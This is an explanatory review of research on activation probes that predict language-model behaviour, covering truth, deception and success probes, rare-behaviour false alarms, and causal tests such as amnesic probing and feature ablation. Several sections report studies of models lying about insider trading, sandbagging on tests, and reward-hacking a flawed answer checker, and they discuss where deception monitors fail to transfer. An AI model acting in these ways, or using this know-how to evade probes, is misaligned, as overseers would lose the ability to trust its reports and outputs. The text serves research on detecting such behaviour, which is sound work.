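Most researchers predict what a model will do on a particular prompt by training a probe on the whole residual stream, usually in a middle layer, rather than by looking at single neurons. Since 2023 they have built probes to predict whether a statement is true, whether a model is deceiving someone, whether it will solve a problem, and which of two tasks it will choose. In each case the label correlates with other properties in the training data, so the probe may have learned one of those instead.

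### Building a behaviour probe

Labels for a model's behaviour have to come from running the model, unlike labels for a truth probe, which can come from an encyclopedia. A model's output is usually partly random, so a single run can give a misleading label. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine prediction tasks for testing such methods, and they run the model many times from the same point to get more reliable labels. One task is to predict whether Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning, and they keep a test case only if at least 45 of 50 continuations agree.

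Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, use probes to predict how often a model will solve a problem. They estimate the true rate from K attempts. For a problem the model solves half the time, this estimate is typically off by √(0.5 · 0.5 / K), which is 0.07 for the 50 attempts they gave their smaller models and 0.22 for the five they gave a larger one. No probe can predict this sampling error, so it limits the score even a perfect probe could reach.

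The researcher also decides which tokens the probe may read. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on pairs of prompts with the same unfinished fact, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". One prompt begins by describing the model as an honest assistant, the other as a deceptive one. The probe reads only the tokens of the fact, because the opening instruction contains the label. Attention heads can still carry information about the word "deceptive" to later tokens, so the probe may detect the instruction rather than an intention to deceive.

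If the probe reads several tokens, it has to pool them into one score. It can use only the last token, average over all of them, or learn how much weight each one deserves:

score = Σ aₛ(w·xₛ), with a = softmax(q·x₁, …, q·xₙ)

Here xₛ is the residual stream at token s, and training sets both the probe direction w and a second vector q, which picks out the relevant tokens. Bajwa and Poesio compared the three methods on deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), and found that the best method depended on the behaviour and the data.

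Researchers usually find w by logistic regression or by subtracting the average vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty λ|w|² on large weights to limit memorisation. Lugoloobi and colleagues choose the layer, the token position and λ together by cross-validation. They train on four-fifths of the training data, test on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been used for testing.

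Turning a probe's score into an alarm requires a threshold. AUROC needs no threshold because it depends only on how the probe ranks examples, and Bajwa and Poesio prefer it because a threshold set on one dataset may not suit another. Ivanova and colleagues instead try 99 thresholds on a validation set and apply the best one unchanged to new data. They score each threshold by multiplying the share of positives that the probe detects by the share of negatives that it clears. A detector that always raises an alarm scores 0 on this measure, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25.

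### Why researchers often choose middle layers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained classifiers on activations from five layers of OPT-6.7B, a 32-layer model, to tell true statements from false ones. Accuracy was 65% in layer 16, 71% in layer 20, 69% in layer 24, 65% in layer 28 and 64% in the last layer. They had expected accuracy to peak at an intermediate layer, because layers near the input mostly process simple features of the text and the last layer predicts the next token.

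Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used activation patching to find the useful vectors. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Then they copied in the residual stream from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", one layer and one token position at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Three groups of vectors affected the answer. The first was at the city's name and probably represents the city. The second was at the statement's last word and full stop, and they took their probe's input from this group, at layer 15 of 40. The third was at the end of the prompt, where the logit lens already gives words such as "true".

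This experiment explains the preference for middle layers better than accuracy alone does. A probe on too early a layer reads the parts of the statement before the model has combined them, and a probe on too late a layer may read only the word the model is about to write. The experiment also shows that the token position matters as much as the layer. The best layer varies, and researchers normally find it by trying several.

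### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell made most of their 6,084 statements from tables of facts about topics such as cities, animals and companies. They made false versions of statements like "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" by using the number from another row. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one topic. The classifier was a small network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. Its average accuracy was 71% on activations from OPT-6.7B and 83% on activations from LLaMA 2 7B. The same classifier reached only 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, and prompting OPT with a few labelled examples also gave 54%.

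Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B and then tested the classifiers on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
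| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

Accuracy on the negated facts was below chance. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy was still at most 60%. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned something that coincides with truth in simple statements but not in general.

One possibility is that the probe detects association between words. "Earth", "orbits" and "sun" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe that detected only association would be wrong about a negated fact whenever it was right about the original. Its accuracy would fall from 0.81 on the original facts to 0.19 on the negated ones, whereas a probe that detected truth would stay at 0.81. The observed accuracy of 0.37 is between the two, which suggests that the probe detects a mixture of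 association and truth.

They found a clearer failure in contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements to give probabilities p and p′ that minimise

(1 − p − p′)² + min(p, p′)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them to 0. A truth detector satisfies both, but so does a detector of the word "not", which gives every plain statement 1 and every negated one 0. The probe on the last layer learned to detect "not", even though Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the two kinds of statement separately to try to hide the difference. Its average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%.

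More varied training data can rule out particular correlates but not all of them. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have fit these datasets as well as truth did, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Separating truth from common belief requires statements on which the two differ, and people often can't agree on how to label those. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so labels a cow on a beach as a camel.

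### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark's answer to the negation problem was to train on statements together with their opposites. A simplified model shows why this can work. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let a be +1 if its words are closely associated and −1 if not, and suppose the residual stream contains

x = t·u + a·v

where u is a truth direction and v an association direction. In plain statements a equals t, so the true ones average u + v and the false ones −u − v. Subtracting the averages gives 2(u + v), a mixture of both directions. In a true statement with "not", a is −1, so x = u − v, and its score is proportional to

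(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

This is negative whenever the association direction is the longer of the two, which would explain accuracies below chance. If the training set has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, association cancels out, so the true statements average u, the false ones average −u, and their difference is 2u.

In LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities were more accurate on average on other datasets than probes trained on the plain statements alone, mostly because they did better on other negated statements. Probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y") also did better when the training data included the opposite comparisons. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, which have little in common with number comparisons.

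Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes had only learned how probable a text is. Truth and the text's log-probability had a correlation of 0.85 for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones, because a model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". They trained a comparison probe on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It did well where truth and probability agree but worse than chance where they conflict, so the truth probes had learned something other than probability.

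In the larger models, probes trained by different methods had similar accuracy but different directions. If an irrelevant feature's direction overlaps with u, logistic regression tilts its boundary to avoid that feature, which helps classification but moves w away from u. The difference of averages doesn't make this adjustment. When Marks and Tegmark added the directions to the 13-billion-parameter model's residual stream, the difference of averages, trained on plain and negated city statements, closed 85% of the gap between the model's answers to false and true statements. The logistic regression direction closed only 33%. The difference of averages between likely and unlikely text closed 70%, although it classified truth badly.

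*Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that Azaria and Mitchell trained only on affirmative statements, so their failure on negations doesn't mean that models lack a linear representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark provide good evidence that larger models have one for simple facts. But they used only uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

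### Deception outside the training data

A model can also deceive without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some open models reliably do this with misleading statements. Even a perfect falsehood detector would miss such deception. Deception probes therefore need examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, but these examples also differ in ways other than honesty, and a probe may detect those differences instead.

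Bajwa and Poesio use test data designed to rule some of these out. In one set of 54 examples, the model's answer is identical in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the situation described beforehand makes it deceptive. A classifier that reads only the answer therefore can't beat chance. In their sycophancy data, 29% of the candid replies agree with a user who is right, so a probe that has learned to detect agreement will misclassify them.

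Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured how well a deception probe works in new situations. They used datasets from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., Apollo Research, 2025). They trained the probe on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Two of the three test sets concern a model that hides insider trading, either in a report or when asked to confirm what it did. The third concerns sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

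| AUROC | Trading, report | Trading, confirmation | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on role-play | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Probe trained on the test situation | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The second row uses held-out examples from the same situation, so the residual stream contains enough information to separate the classes, but the role-play probe reads it along the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars then reduced the activations to their 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training data vary most, and searched for a subset on which a role-play probe would transfer. With 8 to 15 components, chosen using labels from the test situation, the probe reached 0.929 on trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The components the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set.

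Nobody has labels for a situation that hasn't occurred yet, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it and judge how well it would generalise. Using the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC to 0.881 on trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. These results come from one layer of one model. They also don't show that the transferable components represent deception, since a correlate of deception that all the datasets share would transfer too.

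Most of these tests rely on prompts that make a model lie. *Did you lie* also trained 13 reasoning models to lie, and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt caused the lying, but every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse when training caused it.

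### Predicting success before the answer

A probe can also predict whether a model will solve a problem before the model starts its answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues read the residual stream at the last few tokens of the prompt, which are part of the chat format and identical for every question. They compared their probes with two baselines that use only the question's text. The first is the question's length. The second is a linear classifier that predicts success from TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) scores, which count each word in the question and give more weight to words that occur in few of the other questions.

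| AUROC | Share solved | Linear probe | MLP probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, low effort | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, medium effort | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, high effort | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
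| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The linear probe usually beats both baselines, by 0.20 in the first row. But question length predicts success better than the probe in the second row, and TF-IDF does in the last row. Without the baseline columns, an AUROC of 0.81 for code would look like good evidence that the model represents its own chances of success.

The linear probe gets worse as GPT-OSS-20B spends more effort on reasoning. At high effort, an MLP probe reaches 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that the information is still there but harder to separate linearly. The evidence is mixed, since the MLP probe was slightly worse than the linear one at medium effort. In predicting success rates on competition problems, the MLP probe's rank correlation fell to 0.11 at high effort, compared with 0.40 for the linear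 probe. The model also fails on only 8% of problems at high effort, and the figures are averages over three datasets, one of which (AIME 2025) has only 30 problems. With longer reasoning, more also happens after the probe is applied.

The competition problems come with difficulty scores based on students' results. Linear probes predicted these human scores better (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the models' own success rates (0.40 to 0.64), though some of that gap may be noise from estimating success rates with few attempts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probes predicted failures better than the human scores did at every level of effort, so they must have learned more than what people find hard.

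Why a probe works matters little when it is used to choose between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues used a probe's predictions to send each problem to a suitable model, and matched their best single model on the MATH dataset at up to 70% lower cost.

### The preference probe

A stronger text baseline than TF-IDF is a second language model that encodes the text. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used one to test a probe for which tasks a model prefers. They repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks and let the model choose which to do, then fitted a score μ to each task that best explained the choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on such a probe, gives the formula

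P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each task, and a lead of 1 means an 84% chance. The probe then has to predict μ from the residual stream after a single task, without seeing any choice.

On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. On topics left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. A probe on a separate text encoder's vectors did worse for both models. In the earlier report, the correlation on new topics was 0.35 with a small text encoder and 0.82 with Gemma's own activations. The same report found a correlation of 0.63 using activations from Gemma before its training as an assistant. That version hadn't yet learned the assistant's preferences, so some of the signal must come from what the tasks are about.

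Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's preferences to separate a task's content from how the model rates it. With an ordinary prompt, the probe scored harmful responses 4.52 lower on average than harmless ones on the same topic. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful responses 1.15 higher. For the text encoder, the gap on the same conversations only shrank, from −3.23 to −1.01. This is good evidence that the probe isn't just detecting harmful content.

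Transfer is weaker for ranking all tasks. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, and the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.243. That is clearly better than assuming the character shares the assistant's preferences, but it explains only about 6% of the variance. In the earlier report, transfer to a sadistic character failed altogether (−0.16).

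Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the probe direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other, at 6% of the residual stream's usual length. When Gemma responded, it chose the first of these tasks about 99% of the time, or about 1% with the signs reversed. A random direction had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths, up to 6%, after seeing the results, partly to keep the text coherent. The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, at a strength of 3%. The choice of layer may also explain some of the difference, because the later study found that steering worked best at layer 23 and reading at layer 32, whereas the earlier probe came from layer 31. Bajwa and Poesio likewise found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best one for detection.

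### Rare behaviours and false alarms

Developers who want to detect a dangerous behaviour may have thousands of harmless examples but only a few of the behaviour itself. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, asked whether the extra negative examples help. They trained probes to detect spam in Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers in Llama 3.3 70B, keeping only cases where the model knew the right answer. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of only as many as there were positives raised the AUROC of the best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

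This is roughly what one would expect for a probe that subtracts averages. If each coordinate of the residual stream varies by σ² within both classes, the error in the difference has a variance of

σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋

for n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples. With five of each, that is 0.4σ². Raising the negatives to 1,750 cuts it to 0.2σ², but no number of negatives can lower it further. With 100 of each it is already 0.02σ², so there is little left to gain.

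Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real spam, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned the writing model's style. On text messages instead of emails, the extra non-spam examples slightly lowered the share of spam that the probes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

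All these tests used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which hides a problem with rare behaviours. If π is the share of cases with the behaviour, r the share of those that the probe detects and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

A probe that detects 95% of cases of a behaviour and wrongly flags 1% of other cases will raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 cases. Among 100,000 cases, 100 show the behaviour and the probe detects 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are true. On a balanced test set, about 99% of the same probe's alarms would be true.

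Such a probe is still useful as a first filter, because checking 1,094 cases is easier than checking 100,000. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be true. Confirming a rate that low takes about 3,200 ordinary cases with no false alarms, which is more than most of these test sets contain.

A probe can have a fairly high AUROC and still detect few positive cases at a low false-alarm rate. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, detecting 95% of positive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of 0.997. The plain role-play probe's AUROC of 0.874 on trading confirmations would correspond to detecting only about 24% at the same false-alarm rate.

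### When reading the text is enough

In some cases, a probe works well but is unnecessary. In one 2026 experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic by reinforcement learning and planted an error in the program that checked the answers, so that it also accepted the sum of the numbers with minus signs ignored. The prompt gave this sum as a previous attempt. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the sum every time. A linear probe separated copied from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. However, comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every copied answer, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98.

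The researcher then changed the program to require written steps, which could have led to a better-disguised trick. No such trick appeared, and the model learned to calculate correctly. The experiment shows that a probe can score almost perfectly and still add nothing to a one-line check. It used one small model on a toy task, so it doesn't show that hidden tricks are rare in general.

Another baseline is to ask a model to classify its own statements as true or false. Anthropic reports that this detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, and that its best method only raised the average to 0.88. Asking the model also worked for lies it had learned to tell in training.

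When a probe predicts better than a language model reading the text, the information it uses may still be in the text. Ivanova and colleagues tried to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within 100 tokens. Probes trained on other subjects had an AUROC above 0.90 on mathematics puzzles. GPT-5.2, which read the written reasoning, answered "yes" in more than nine out of ten cases and did worse than chance. But a TF-IDF classifier also did far better than GPT-5.2, so the text contained useful information that GPT-5.2 did not use. Across the study's seven main tasks, TF-IDF and a probe with learned pooling were among the best methods on new data.

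A claim that activations predict behaviour needs at least two text-based comparisons. One is with a capable model that reads the text, and the other is with a classifier trained on the text with the same labels as the probe, preferably using a strong text encoder as well as word counts. Simple quantities such as length need a separate check. For example, long chains of reasoning are more likely to be near their end, so Ivanova and colleagues balanced the two classes within each 500-token range of length and for each prompt. Control tasks test whether the probe has memorised its labels.

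The baselines must also use the same text as the probe, up to the same token. The AUROC of 0.998 for copied answers came from tokens that included the answer, so the fair baseline was to check the answer directly. At the last token of the prompt, where a warning would have been useful, the probe's AUROC was 0.565.

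## Whether the model uses what the probe reads, 2020 to 2026

Even a probe that beats every text-based classifier may read information that the model doesn't use to produce its output. Researchers have tested for this by training models on tasks for which a property was useless, removing a property from a model's internal vectors, and splitting probes into parts that they could ablate in groups.

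### Decoding a useless property

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs of MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, they kept the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense no longer varied, it couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same models on a sample of the same size drawn from all the pairs. They then repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

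The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, and they had to recognise the property in new sentences where it did vary. The words that carried the property in the probe's test set never carried it in the probe's training set, so the probe could not succeed by memorising individual words. The table shows the results for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence, where guessing would give 50%.

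| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training (%) | Probe accuracy, property constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which an earlier project had trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings and trained on all of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random embeddings, holding tense constant made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. Training pushes a model to keep information that lowers its loss, but often creates no pressure to remove other information.

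The filtered training sets weren't entirely clean, because the rules for labelling tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task that avoids this problem. Models decided whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and half of the strings had a "c" inserted at a random later position. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although that letter was irrelevant to the task. When they shrank the network from 600 units to 10, the probe got worse but the model did the task equally well, so a larger model may carry more information that the task doesn't require.

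### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly. If a model uses a property to predict words, removing the property should make its predictions worse. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed its direction w from every vector x:

x′ = x − (x·w)w / |w|²

The new vector has a dot product of zero with w, so the probe can no longer tell the classes apart. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they repeated both steps until a probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

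They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts a hidden word from the words around it. With nothing removed, BERT predicted the word correctly about 57% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Words right after random removal (%) | Words right after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
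| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The 12 part-of-speech tags are the clearest example of a property that BERT uses. Removing them lowered accuracy by 24 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 2. Most of the loss was on grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell from 43% to 34%. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them in earlier layers, but its last layer hardly depended on them.

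Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with a property's importance. This result is weak because it compares only six properties, and it comes from a version of the experiment in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. Lost accuracy is also a doubtful measure of importance, because in both versions it ranks the properties in the same order as the number of directions removed. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so for grammatical relations the procedure removed everything, and random removal did equal damage. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing the importance of different properties for this reason.

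Removing one direction, the difference between the class averages d = μ₊ − μ₋, is enough to hide a two-class property from linear probes. Both classes then have the same average μ, where a linear probe's score is w·μ + b. The usual loss functions are convex, so the probe's average loss on each class is at least its loss at that score. A probe that gives every example this constant score therefore does at least as well. By the same argument, removing 11 directions is enough for 12 classes. Both numbers are smaller than the 35 and 240 directions in the table.

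Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that the repeated removal in amnesic probing also makes random changes to the vectors. Mean projection, which removes the directions between class averages, and LEACE, which is designed to make the smallest sufficient change, were more targeted. Neither prevents a non-linear probe, or a later layer of the model, from recovering the property.

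*Probing via Prompting* removed attention heads instead of directions. For each property, it removed the 96 of GPT-2's 144 heads that mattered most. Removing the heads for named entities raised the model's loss the most, by 4.22. Ranking the properties by this increase gave a different order from ranking them by probe accuracy. But the removed heads probably carry other information too, so the increase may overstate a property's importance.

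A probe may also work best in a different layer from the one where the property matters most. When BERT could see the word, probes decoded the 12 tags with over 80% accuracy in every layer, but removing the tag information did the most damage in layer 11 of 12. When the word was hidden, layer 3 was among the layers where removal did the most damage, although probes became accurate only towards the last layers. Most studies choose a layer by probe accuracy, so they can miss the layers where an intervention would have the largest effect.

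### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues asked which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and had it label statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar topics as true or false. Their probe was the truth direction from *Truth is Universal*, computed at layer 20 on the last token of the prompt. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

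They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to split the residual stream into parts. If fᵢ is a feature's activation and dᵢ its output vector, the probe's score is approximately

w·x ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by the average size of ∂M/∂fᵢ, where M is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The two rankings shared two features in their top 16 and 22 in their top 200. These overlaps are well above chance (0.02 and 2.4) but make up only 11% to 13% of each list. The correlation between the full rankings was 0.10.

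They then removed groups of features by subtracting each feature's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12.2% and probe-only features 8.5%. Every answer was still either "True" or "False", so the flips didn't come from the model producing incoherent output.

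A further comparison, averaged over five runs, included 16 features chosen by a method that takes their activations into account.

| Removed from the residual stream | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1 | – |
| 16 features with large contributions to the probe score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| 16 features high on both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
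| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The probe direction as a whole affects the answers, but alignment alone is a poor way to find the features responsible. Only 3 of the 16 best-aligned features were among those with large contributions. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to alignment leaving out activations, since a well-aligned feature has no effect when it is inactive. That can't be the full explanation, because removing the best-aligned features took away 13.9% of the residual stream's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features. Ranking by absolute value may also contribute, because it mixes features that push towards "True" with features that push towards "False", so their effects partly cancel.

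The experiment is weaker evidence about deception. Before any removal, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing the shared features changed 86 of these answers to "False", and 4 of the 90 "False" answers to "True". Tiwari and colleagues see the one-sided effect as evidence of causal control, but because most answers were "True", most changes would go this way even if both answers were equally likely to change. The rate was still higher for "True" answers (12%) than for "False" ones (4%), so the features may support the answer "True" whatever the statement. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal didn't make the model honest.

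The results also depend on the autoencoder. Its reconstruction had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real residual stream, which was good enough for this probe but not for one that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B. The reconstruction preserved only 26% of the second probe's signal. The other 74% was in the reconstruction error, so an analysis of features alone would have missed most of the signal. Removing 50 selected features changed 33% of the second probe's predictions on the reconstruction but only 2% on the real residual stream.

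Tiwari and colleagues left out a logistic regression probe because its most important features depended on how strongly training penalised large weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% for every penalty they tried, but the features it ranked highest changed. About 23 of its top 30 features matched those of the unpenalised probe at the weakest penalty, and only about 4 did at the strongest. A shortlist of value vectors based on logistic regression could be equally unstable.

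### Tracing a toxicity probe to its first layer

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues traced which features raised a probe's score in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature found in one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. Researchers normally use such a model to trace which features raised the next token's logit.

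In Gemma, two features in the first layer explained most of the toxicity probe's signal. One responds to insults about a person's mental capacity, the other to expletives and slurs. Each appeared in about half the prompts and shifted the predicted probe score by more than 17 points. Palit and colleagues trained the probe on toxic sentences paired with polite rewrites so that it couldn't rely on topic, but it could still learn to recognise the swear words that the rewrites leave out.

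This finding comes from a regression that predicted the probe's score from the features present in 100 prompts, not from an ablation of the two features. The descriptions of these features may also be incomplete. The feature for expletives and slurs appeared in 87 of 100 film reviews, with nearly the same activation for positive and negative ones, so it must respond to something besides swearing.

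Palit and colleagues ablated larger groups of features, sorted by whether the features appeared in the graph for the probe score, the graph for the next token, or both. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Features removed | Toxicity probe score | Next token changed (%) | Truth probe score | Next token changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0 | 29.8 | 25 |
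| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100 | 41.8 | 100 |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38 | 2.9 | 67 |

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model represents a concept and chooses its next word through separate mechanisms. Their selection of features favours this result, because the first group excludes every feature that the method had linked to the next token. They also didn't compare the groups with the same number of random features. The probabilities of other tokens could change even when the top token stays the same, and a single token doesn't show whether the model would go on to write something toxic. The shared features had a large effect, especially for truth, which suggests that the two mechanisms overlap considerably.

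A method by Leask and Al Moubayed takes a probe apart without an autoencoder or transcoder. They rewrite its direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activation vectors while keeping the probe's performance:

w ≈ c₁x₁ + … + c₁₀x₁₀

The score w·x then compares a new vector x with ten stored ones. If each stored vector comes from a known text, a researcher can read the ten texts and check whether they share some other property, such as swearing. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights always gives a weighted sum of its training vectors, so the new finding is that ten can be enough. The ten vectors help explain what the probe detects, but they don't show whether the model uses it.

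### What steering and ablation can prove

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) notes that a successful probe need not have a causal link to the output, but that researchers have steered transformers through the representations that probes identified. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction. For small changes, if g is the gradient of some output score M with respect to the residual stream, then

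steering with αw changes M by about α(g·w)

ablating w changes M by about −(x·w)(g·w) / |w|²

The effect of steering along a direction depends only on how sensitive the output is to that direction, while the effect of ablating it also depends on x·w, how much of the direction the input contains.

Steering along a probe's direction and ablating that direction can both affect the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers. The first is 1 for toxic text and −1 for harmless text, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary text, and the output measure M equals it. A probe with w = (1, 1) classifies every text correctly. Adding 3w raises M from 0 to 3, so steering works even though the second number never changes in ordinary text. Ablating w changes a toxic text's vector from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and lowers M to −0.5,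 which makes the model appear to use the toxicity signal.

Removing random directions would probably not reveal this error in a large model, because a random direction barely overlaps with the unused route. The difference between the class averages, which is (2, 0) here, avoids the error, since neither adding nor removing it affects M. It contains only directions along which the two classes differ on average, although these may include correlates of the label such as topic.

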